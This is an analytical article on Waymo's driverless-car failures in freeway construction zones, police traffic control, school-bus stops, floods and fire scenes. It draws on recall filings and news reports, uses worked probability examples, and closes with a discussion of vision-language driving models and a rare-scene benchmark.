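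The method has a more basic limit in construction zones. It models uncertainty from sensor noise, distance and blocked views, but a closed freeway lane may be smooth, well-lit asphalt in plain sight. Unless the training labels mark coned-off asphalt as non-drivable, the network can classify it as drivable with 99% confidence, because the surface itself is drivable. The monitors for unfamiliar scenes described earlier might catch these cases, but they have high false-alarm rates.

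Ryu and colleagues also found that a planner which avoids uncertain areas tends to swerve out of its lane. They added a training term that keeps the path near the lane centre wherever the human driver stayed near it. Without a similar safeguard, a car can leave its lane to avoid one hazard and run into a worse one. Part of what Waymo reported to regulators in 2026 resembles this problem.

### Thirteen cars in five weeks

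Waymo first offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its recall report, published by NHTSA as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and amended on 2 July 2026, describes the problems that followed.

On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a freeway construction zone. On 19 April, five more did the same. Road agencies had planned these closures in advance. On 20 April, Waymo's Field Safety Committee met and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them.

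On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction by driving between the cones that closed the adjacent lane. The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until it had found the root causes. Publicly, Waymo cited no incident and said it was working to "integrate recent technical learnings into our software" (SFist, 2026).

One passenger's account probably describes one of the seven incursions. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) reports that Elliot Slade was about five minutes into a trip on Highway 101 when his car reached a construction zone. It tried to merge into other lanes, then "went through the cones and then sped up straight away". A highway patrol car chased it while officers shouted at it to stop. The car left the zone and took an exit into a residential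 neighbourhood. Slade posted about the ride on 19 May, the day after the incursions.

Waymo's Safety Board decided on 8 June to recall all 3,871 vehicles running the fifth-generation software that could drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo told NHTSA that a car might enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed because its software gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the road, did not recognise the zone, or both. Waymo did not say how many cars had made each mistake.

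### Two mistakes that look alike

An invented example shows how the two causes combine. A car is in an open lane beside a coned-off one, and the truck ahead brakes sharply. If the car stays behind the truck and brakes hard, the driver behind has a 2% chance of hitting it. If the penalty for a rear-end collision is 1,000 points, the expected penalty for staying is 20. The expected penalty for moving between the cones is *pw*, where *p* is the software's probability that the lane is closed and *w* is the penalty for entering a closed lane.

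With a penalty of 10, the car goes through the cones even when it is certain that the lane is closed, because 10 is less than 20. The penalty is too low. With a penalty of 50, the car stays out if *p* is above 40%, so whether it enters depends on how well it recognises the zone. Someone watching from the pavement could not tell whether a car entered because its penalty was too low or because it failed to recognise the zone.

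The penalty has to allow for people the car hasn't detected. If a car that enters a closed lane has a 5% chance of hitting a worker, and hitting a worker counts ten times as much as a rear-end collision, *w* is 500. The car should then stay out whenever the chance that the lane is closed exceeds 4%. A planner that counts only the workers it detects will set the penalty far too low in the many closed lanes that look empty.

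The start of Slade's ride fits a wrong priority. The car's attempts to merge suggest that the software had some reason to leave its lane, possibly the cones, but the car drove through them when it couldn't find a gap. It then sped up, which fits a failure to recognise the zone, because software that still detected a possible work zone should have slowed the car. The same car may have made both mistakes within a few seconds. This rests on a frightened passenger's account, and only Waymo's logs could confirm it.

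The six cars in Phoenix are easier to explain. Waymo wrote that they "did not recognize" the closure signs, so their software probably registered no uncertainty about the closure that another hazard could have outweighed.

When self-driving software misses a closure sign, it may have almost no reason to suspect that the road is closed. Suppose one ramp in 500 is closed on a given night, and the software detects a closure sign 95% of the time when there is one. When it detects nothing, the chance that the ramp is closed is about 1 in 10,000, too low for any sensible threshold to make the car slow down. Now suppose the road agency has listed the ramp as closed, and such listings are right 90% of the time. If the software detects no sign, the chance that the ramp is closed is still about 31%, assuming that false detections are rare, so the car has ample reason to take another route.

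The calculation also suggests that the misses had a common cause. At a 5% miss rate, the chance of five independent misses in five attempts is about one in three million. Even with thousands of trips a day, it is more likely that the five cars, all in one city on the same day, encountered a type of sign or a location that the software reads badly.

Scott Moura, of the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC7 that transportation agencies already feed construction data into exchanges that connect to vehicles. These feeds help with planned closures, but not when a crew sets out cones without telling anyone or moves them an hour later.

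### What the recall changed

NHTSA published an earlier version of the recall report on 17 June, in which Waymo promised software that would avoid construction zones and detect that a car was inside one. The July version is more specific. The new software:

- recognises freeway construction zones better;
- gives them more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards;
- reduces speed when the car detects that it *may* be in a zone;
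- responds better to emergency vehicles when the car may be in a zone.

Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and keep cars out of them, and gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that enters one.

A federal recall includes the rule "when unsure, slow down". At 29 m/s (65 mph), a car with a half-second reaction time needs 120 m to stop with firm braking. At 20 m/s (45 mph), it needs 60 m. If a worker steps out 60 m ahead, the slower car stops in time, but the faster one hits the worker at about 24 mph even if it brakes as hard as it can.

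A car that waited until it was certain of a construction zone would slow down too late. But Waymo does not give the probability at which its cars slow down or the speed they slow to. A low threshold makes cars slow to 45 mph for roadside cones on open freeways, with traffic behind them at 65. Braking gently from 65 to 45 mph, at 2 m/s², takes 110 m, so the car also has to detect a possible construction zone well before it reaches the first workers.

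Slowing down under uncertainty would have done little to prevent the Phoenix cars' mistake, because the rule applies only after the software detects uncertainty. Better recognition and the list of planned closures address that mistake, while the change in priorities addresses the other stated cause. That change probably matters most as a car enters a zone, when braking for a possible zone and avoiding a truck may require opposite actions.

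NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), mentions only detecting the zones and avoiding entry. It does not mention the wrong priority, so someone who read only the letter would think that Waymo had a perception problem.

### Two restart dates

Waymo told NHTSA that it began updating the cars on 16 June, began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. According to news reports, the cars returned to freeways more than a month after 25 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) quotes a 29 July Waymo post announcing that freeway routes were back, "starting today in Phoenix". Riders had to join an interest list and wait for approval.

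Both dates can be right if the June restart did not include the public. Waymo (2025) described a similar approach, driving millions of freeway miles with employees and guests before opening the service to everyone. The July post also offered rides to customers, while the recall report refers only to "freeway operations". This is the most likely explanation, though Waymo does not appear to have explained the difference between the dates.

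Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, describes the July announcement as the end of a six-week recall, but Waymo told NHTSA that the software fix had reached its whole fleet a month before the announcement.

Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall* quotes Waymo's statement that it was resuming freeway operations across its entire service area, "including areas with construction". Avoiding those areas entirely would have been more cautious, at least for closures that Waymo knew about in advance.

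### Three more cars

On 5 November, 99 days after public rides resumed, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The date comes from Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

California's DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways, in an order made public on 17 November. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the department had concluded that the freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people and equipment were at work. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*)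 that the new incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that followed the events of 18 May.

Although the order applies only in California, Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all five areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides continue on surface streets, which also have work zones, but at city speeds a car can stop in about a quarter of the distance it needs on a freeway.

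A fleet-wide pause is the safest way to slow down for a company that can't yet tell when its cars should be uncertain. It works even if a car's software registers no uncertainty, because people have made the decision for the whole fleet. But it also takes away the service riders wanted, and Gizmodo reported that some had switched to Uber during the first pause.

### Whether the fix worked

The timing of the incidents can't show whether the June software helped. Waymo had carried the public on freeways for about six months before the May pause, and it reported incursions on three days in that time. In the 99 days after public rides returned, one such day became public. One or two would have been normal at the old rate, so this is consistent with either a modest improvement or none. Nobody outside Waymo knows how many freeway miles its cars drove in either period, or how many closures they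 passed correctly.

The 16 known incursions happened on only four days, so it makes more sense to count days than cars.

In response to the November order, Waymo said the incidents the DMV flagged had caused no injuries or collisions. It told Potter that these were "largely isolated incidents" and that it took public feedback seriously. *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, in Transport Topics, also reported no collisions or injuries from the spring events.

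Those 16 incursions without a collision are weak evidence that the risk is low. If every incursion had a 17% chance of ending in a collision, there would be a 5% chance of 16 independent incursions without one. Cars that entered on the same day may have passed the same workers in the same positions, so the 16 could provide less evidence than independent trials would. Waymo's low crash rates on city streets don't establish that the risk is low either, because the human rate in its comparison excludes freeways.

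"Isolated" is also a doubtful description because three cars entered the same closure. A rare, random error would be unlikely to happen three times in one place. More likely, the software could not handle something about that closure and would have failed again with a fourth car.

Neither Waymo nor the DMV has published enough to say which explanation fits Burlingame, and each would require a different fix. If the cars drove through at full speed, the software probably never suspected a construction zone, so the slow-down rule was never triggered. If they slowed down and went in anyway, the rule worked as Waymo described it, but slowing down was the wrong response because the cars needed to stay out. If the logs show a high probability of a closure along with some other hazard that the cars were avoiding, the June change in priorities did not go far enough.

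To meet the DMV's conditions for a return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The DMV has not set a date for a decision. KQED reports that the order restricts testing as well as normal operation, but Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Both reports can be true if the order covers only driverless cars, or if Waymo is testing in other states.

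Freeway service was still suspended on 20 November, when Anderson (2026) reported on the pause in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*. The DMV does not appear to have lifted its order since.

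## Emergency scenes, school buses and floods

In a disordered scene, the ordinary rules are suspended or the right response depends on what the scene means. Examples include a closed freeway lane, an officer holding back cars at a green light, a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing, and a flooded street.

A scene can be crowded without being disordered. Fifty people may be moving through a busy crossing, but the traffic lights still apply, and the car's main problem is to predict where everyone will walk. A disordered scene can be almost empty, such as a deserted street where an officer is holding up a hand. The car can easily track the officer and forecast their movement, but if it can't interpret the gesture, it will drive on when it should stop.

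### Uncertainty about motion and uncertainty about meaning

Slowing down works well against uncertainty about motion, because each new sensor frame adds evidence about whether a pedestrian has set off.

Suppose a patrol car ahead is driving slowly with its lights flashing. The officers may be holding back all the traffic, or they may be heading for a broken-down truck and willing to let others pass. The software estimates a 20% chance that they are holding traffic back. If flashing lights and a low speed are equally likely in both cases, the estimate will still be 20% after the software has observed them for a hundred frames, or ten seconds. The patrol car then weaves across the lanes. If the software has learned that weaving is 50 times more likely when officers are holding traffic back, the odds rise from 1:4 to 50:4, a probability of about 93%. If it hasn't learned what weaving means,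 its estimate stays at 20%.

Slowing down reduces uncertainty about what a scene means only if it gives time for better software, a remote assistant or a message from the police to clarify it. Even without that help, slowing down makes any collision less severe and gives other people time to step in.

### A traffic break on Interstate 280

Police in California use a weaving manoeuvre called a traffic break to clear debris or protect a crash scene. According to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, one or more patrol cars join the freeway, turn on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody passes. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks when he moved to the state, and the first one confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

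On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol held traffic on northbound Interstate 280 while it cleared debris. *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* (Potter) describes a passenger's video from the front row of traffic. A driverless Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. A patrol car swerved into the gap, and the Waymo went back into line. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) adds that the Waymo had briefly driven onto the shoulder.

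The car slowed down, but it should have stayed behind the police for as long as they controlled the road. Nobody has published what its software perceived. It may not have recognised the patrol cars as police, or it may have recognised them and treated them as slow vehicles to overtake.

A planner that accounts only for motion could easily accept the second choice. Hogan has seen one officer control six lanes alone. Six lanes are about 22 m wide, so a patrol car moving sideways at 2 m/s takes around ten seconds to cross them. A car travelling 5 m/s faster than the patrol car needs about six seconds to go from 10 m behind it to 10 m in front, so there is time to pass, and the calculated collision risk may be low. But one patrol car can hold six lanes only because drivers understand that they shouldn't use the gap, and there may be people on foot in the road ahead who think it is closed.

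The Highway Patrol told reporters that it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident, so it could not have alerted the car to the closure through the company. California's rule allows two minutes to direct driverless cars out of a closed area, which is also slow for a manoeuvre that officers may improvise and finish within minutes.

### Hand signals and a standoff

The incident helped bring about the DMV's freeway order. Waymo issued two recalls on 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers writes that each recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

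The freeway recall lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. This is well above the three cars near Burlingame that the DMV had cited, and it weakens the case that the June software fixed the problem. Waymo has no lasting remedy yet and is keeping the cars off freeways.

The other recall concerns police who direct traffic by hand. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for an officer's signals but did not stay stopped. Waymo had already fixed this with new software when it filed the recall.

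Hogan raises cases that a software update may not settle. A car can lose sight of the person directing traffic, or someone who isn't an officer may wave it through a red light. Obeying every wave is unsafe, but a car that ignores them all will disobey police. Slowing down doesn't show whether the person waving has the authority to direct traffic.

Slowing down can be the wrong response. In December 2025, a Waymo drove through a police standoff in downtown Los Angeles and passed close to a man lying on the ground near a group of police cars. Waymo said the car was there for about 15 seconds. At half the speed, it would have spent about twice as long between the officers and their suspect. It should have turned away before the junction, which required software that could recognise a standoff from a distance.

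### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the driver's side, is out. A self-driving car doesn't need to predict what the children will do, because it can wait until the bus driver folds the arm away.

Waymo's cars often did stop, and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles:

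1. The car was stopped, or was stopping, for a school bus.
2. Its software calculated that the car might be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
3. A feature designed to keep the car from blocking such vehicles gave priority to moving.
4. The car drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

Waymo's release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. During school-bus stops, mistaken predictions then triggered the feature, which already existed, and cars that had stopped correctly went on to pass the bus illegally.

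Not blocking a bus is a good rule when a city bus is waiting to pull out, and San Francisco's transit agency would like Waymo's cars to follow it more often. The same rule is wrong when a school bus is loading. The meaning of the flashing lights determines which rule applies, but the software applied the general rule about not blocking buses instead of the specific rule for school buses.

Waymo traced the first known case of its cars illegally passing a school bus to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then went on. Waymo found the cause in October and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Its Safety Board also considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on a recall.

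Waymo argued that the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working while the cars passed the buses. That lowers the risk, but a bus can hide a child from the sensors at least as well as the SUV did in Santa Monica.

A different error may explain why a Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta, the incident that led NHTSA to open its first investigation. According to NHTSA, the car came out of a side street on the bus's right, crossed in front of the bus close to students who were getting off, and turned left past the stop arm on the far side. The bus would probably have blocked the car's view of the arm from the side street. The car could still have detected the bus and the students, and software with a model of how school buses work could have inferred from them that the arm was probably out.

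### Illegal passes after the fix

TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that a lawyer for the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that Waymo cars had passed school buses five times after the company sent a reassuring letter dated 5 November. Some of those cars may not have had the new software yet, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while students travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so.

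NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for an Austin school bus that was loading students on the other side of the road. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, so a slow rollout can't explain this pass. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

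The software had stopped the car and asked a sensible question, but the human assistant wrongly answered "No", and the design gave that answer enough weight to move the car. Suppose the software put the chance that the bus's signals were active at 90%, and assistants get such questions wrong 2% of the time. After a "No", the odds that the signals are active are 9 × 0.02/0.98 = 0.18, which is a 16% chance. If passing an active bus is treated as being as bad as 1,000 seconds of delay, driving on has an expected penalty of about 155 seconds, while waiting for the bus to leave might take 30. With these numbers, the car should have stayed where it was unless the software's estimate was much lower than 90%. The NTSB hasn't published that estimate.

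On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

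NHTSA says most of the Waymo school bus incidents it counted came after the software fix, but this is weak evidence that the fix failed, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and around nine months of school followed before NHTSA opened the query. If the monthly rate hadn't changed, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the fix. If NHTSA's count covers the whole period and the majority is narrow, the rate may have fallen by about three quarters, and by more per car if the fleet grew. Outsiders can't calculate the change because NHTSA marked the total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

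Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and not every illegal pass leads to a citation. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA's table lists only eight citations from the Austin district, against the 19 violations the district documented, and could not explain the difference. The illegal passes continued after the fix, but nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can tell how often, or whether the January pass was typical. If it was, the remaining problem is in how the software and the assistants work together, which the November 2025 fix didn't address.

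### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo wrote in the resulting recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". This is the clearest case in the public record of a car that slowed down under uncertainty, as the rule requires, but should not have continued.

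Waymo left the space for the cause blank, so the filing doesn't explain why the car didn't stop. The defect affects "higher speed roadways", which suggests that the software balanced the danger of stopping in fast traffic against the danger of the water. At 40 mph, a car needs about 49 m for a firm stop. If it detected the water any closer than that, it could avoid the flood only by braking harder than that. It could also have kept slowing until it stopped. The filing doesn't give the distance at which it detected the water.

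Slowing down helps in shallow water because it keeps the tyres in contact with the road, but it does little in deep water. A car that weighs 2.2 tonnes and has a floor area of 8 m² begins to float at any speed when the water is about 28 cm above its floor, since it then displaces its own weight. The sensors detect the surface of the water, and approaching more slowly doesn't reveal how deep it is.

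The table gives invented penalties for each choice, with 1,000 points for losing control of the car in deep water. Stopping has a penalty of 20 points because another driver might hit the car from behind.

| Choice | Shallow water | Deep water | Average if 10% likely to be deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 50 | 1,000 | 145 |
| Slow down and go through | 1 | 1,000 | 101 |
| Stop before the water | 20 | 20 | 20 |

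Slowing down is never worse than keeping speed here, so a planner that compared only those two options would always slow down and go through. If the planner can also stop, stopping is the best choice once the chance of deep water passes 2%. When a car has detected "potentially untraversable" water, that chance should be well above 2%.

On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 recalled vehicles away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. NHTSA described the defect as software that could let a car "slow and then drive into standing water", and noted that the final remedy was still in development. The interim measure works without the software judging water depth, but it relies on an accurate forecast of where water will collect, which would not include flooding from a burst main on a dry day.

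### Fires and crowds

At a fire scene, a car should avoid hoses for reasons that a collision check doesn't include. A hose is only a few centimetres high, and a car can drive over it without being damaged, but doing so can damage the hose or interrupt the firefighters' water supply. In January 2023, a Cruise car drove into a fire scene in San Francisco, and firefighters broke its front window to keep it from driving over their hoses. By August, the city's fire department had logged 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work.

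The count covers both Cruise and Waymo, and includes cars that blocked fire crews as well as cars that entered a scene. It doesn't include mileage, so it can't be used to calculate a rate or compare the cars with human drivers, who also block fire engines. It does show that the Cruise case wasn't unique. The Cruise car should have stopped sooner, but stopping was the wrong response for the Waymo that firefighters had to move during the San Francisco power cut. At a fire, a car may need to stop, back up or leave by another street, depending on what the crew is trying to do.

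Stopping for a crowd can also leave a car open to attack. In February 2024, people celebrating in San Francisco's Chinatown surrounded an empty Waymo, smashed its windows and set it on fire. Stopping for people in the road is nearly always right, and a car can't push through them even if they are hostile. The time to avoid the crowd was earlier, when the car could still have taken another street.

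### Software that can interpret a scene

Developers have tried to supply the missing knowledge with vision-language models, neural networks trained on large collections of images and text. Ordinary driving data contain few traffic breaks or house fires, but photographs, news reports and police manuals cover many of them. In the patrol-car example, such a model might already associate weaving police cars with a traffic break.

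In 2025, Waymo described a driving model with a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data to react quickly. The slow part, a vision-language model based on Google's Gemini and trained further on Waymo's driving data, interprets camera images of rare or complicated scenes. Both feed the part of the system that forecasts other road users' movements and proposes paths for the car. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire, which the car may have room to pass even though another route is the better choice.

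In this design, slowing down has a use that it lacked in the patrol-car example, because it gives the slow model more time to interpret the scene. If the model needs two seconds, the car travels 58 m in that time at 29 m/s and 16 m at 8 m/s, so slowing down early lets the model finish before the car reaches the hoses or the water. Two seconds would be far too long for a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, so the fast part has to handle that case alone.

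Waymo also published a test of rare scenes in 2025. Its 4,021 recorded clips, each 20 seconds long, show situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving, including construction zones and unusual vehicles. A system receives the camera images, the car's recent motion and a route instruction, and plans a path for the next five seconds. Human raters scored several possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10, and the system's score depends on how its path compares with the rated paths.

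Poutine, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, won the 2025 contest on this test with a score of 7.99. The runner-up, also a vision-language model, scored 7.74, and a public baseline scored 7.53. On a separate set of scenes, an earlier version of Poutine came close to the score of the recorded human driving.

These results are good evidence that a fairly small model can plan sensible paths in unusual scenes from camera images, but weaker evidence that it understands those scenes. The systems' scores differ by less than half a point on a ten-point scale, and keeping to the lane at a moderate speed is probably an acceptable answer in many of the clips. A system can also get a good average score despite a few very bad answers, such as a path over a fire hose.

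The clips are recordings, so a planned path doesn't change what happens next. A five-second path can show that a car would stop for a school bus, but not whether the car would still be waiting half a minute later, after other drivers had gone past and a remote assistant had told it the signals were off.
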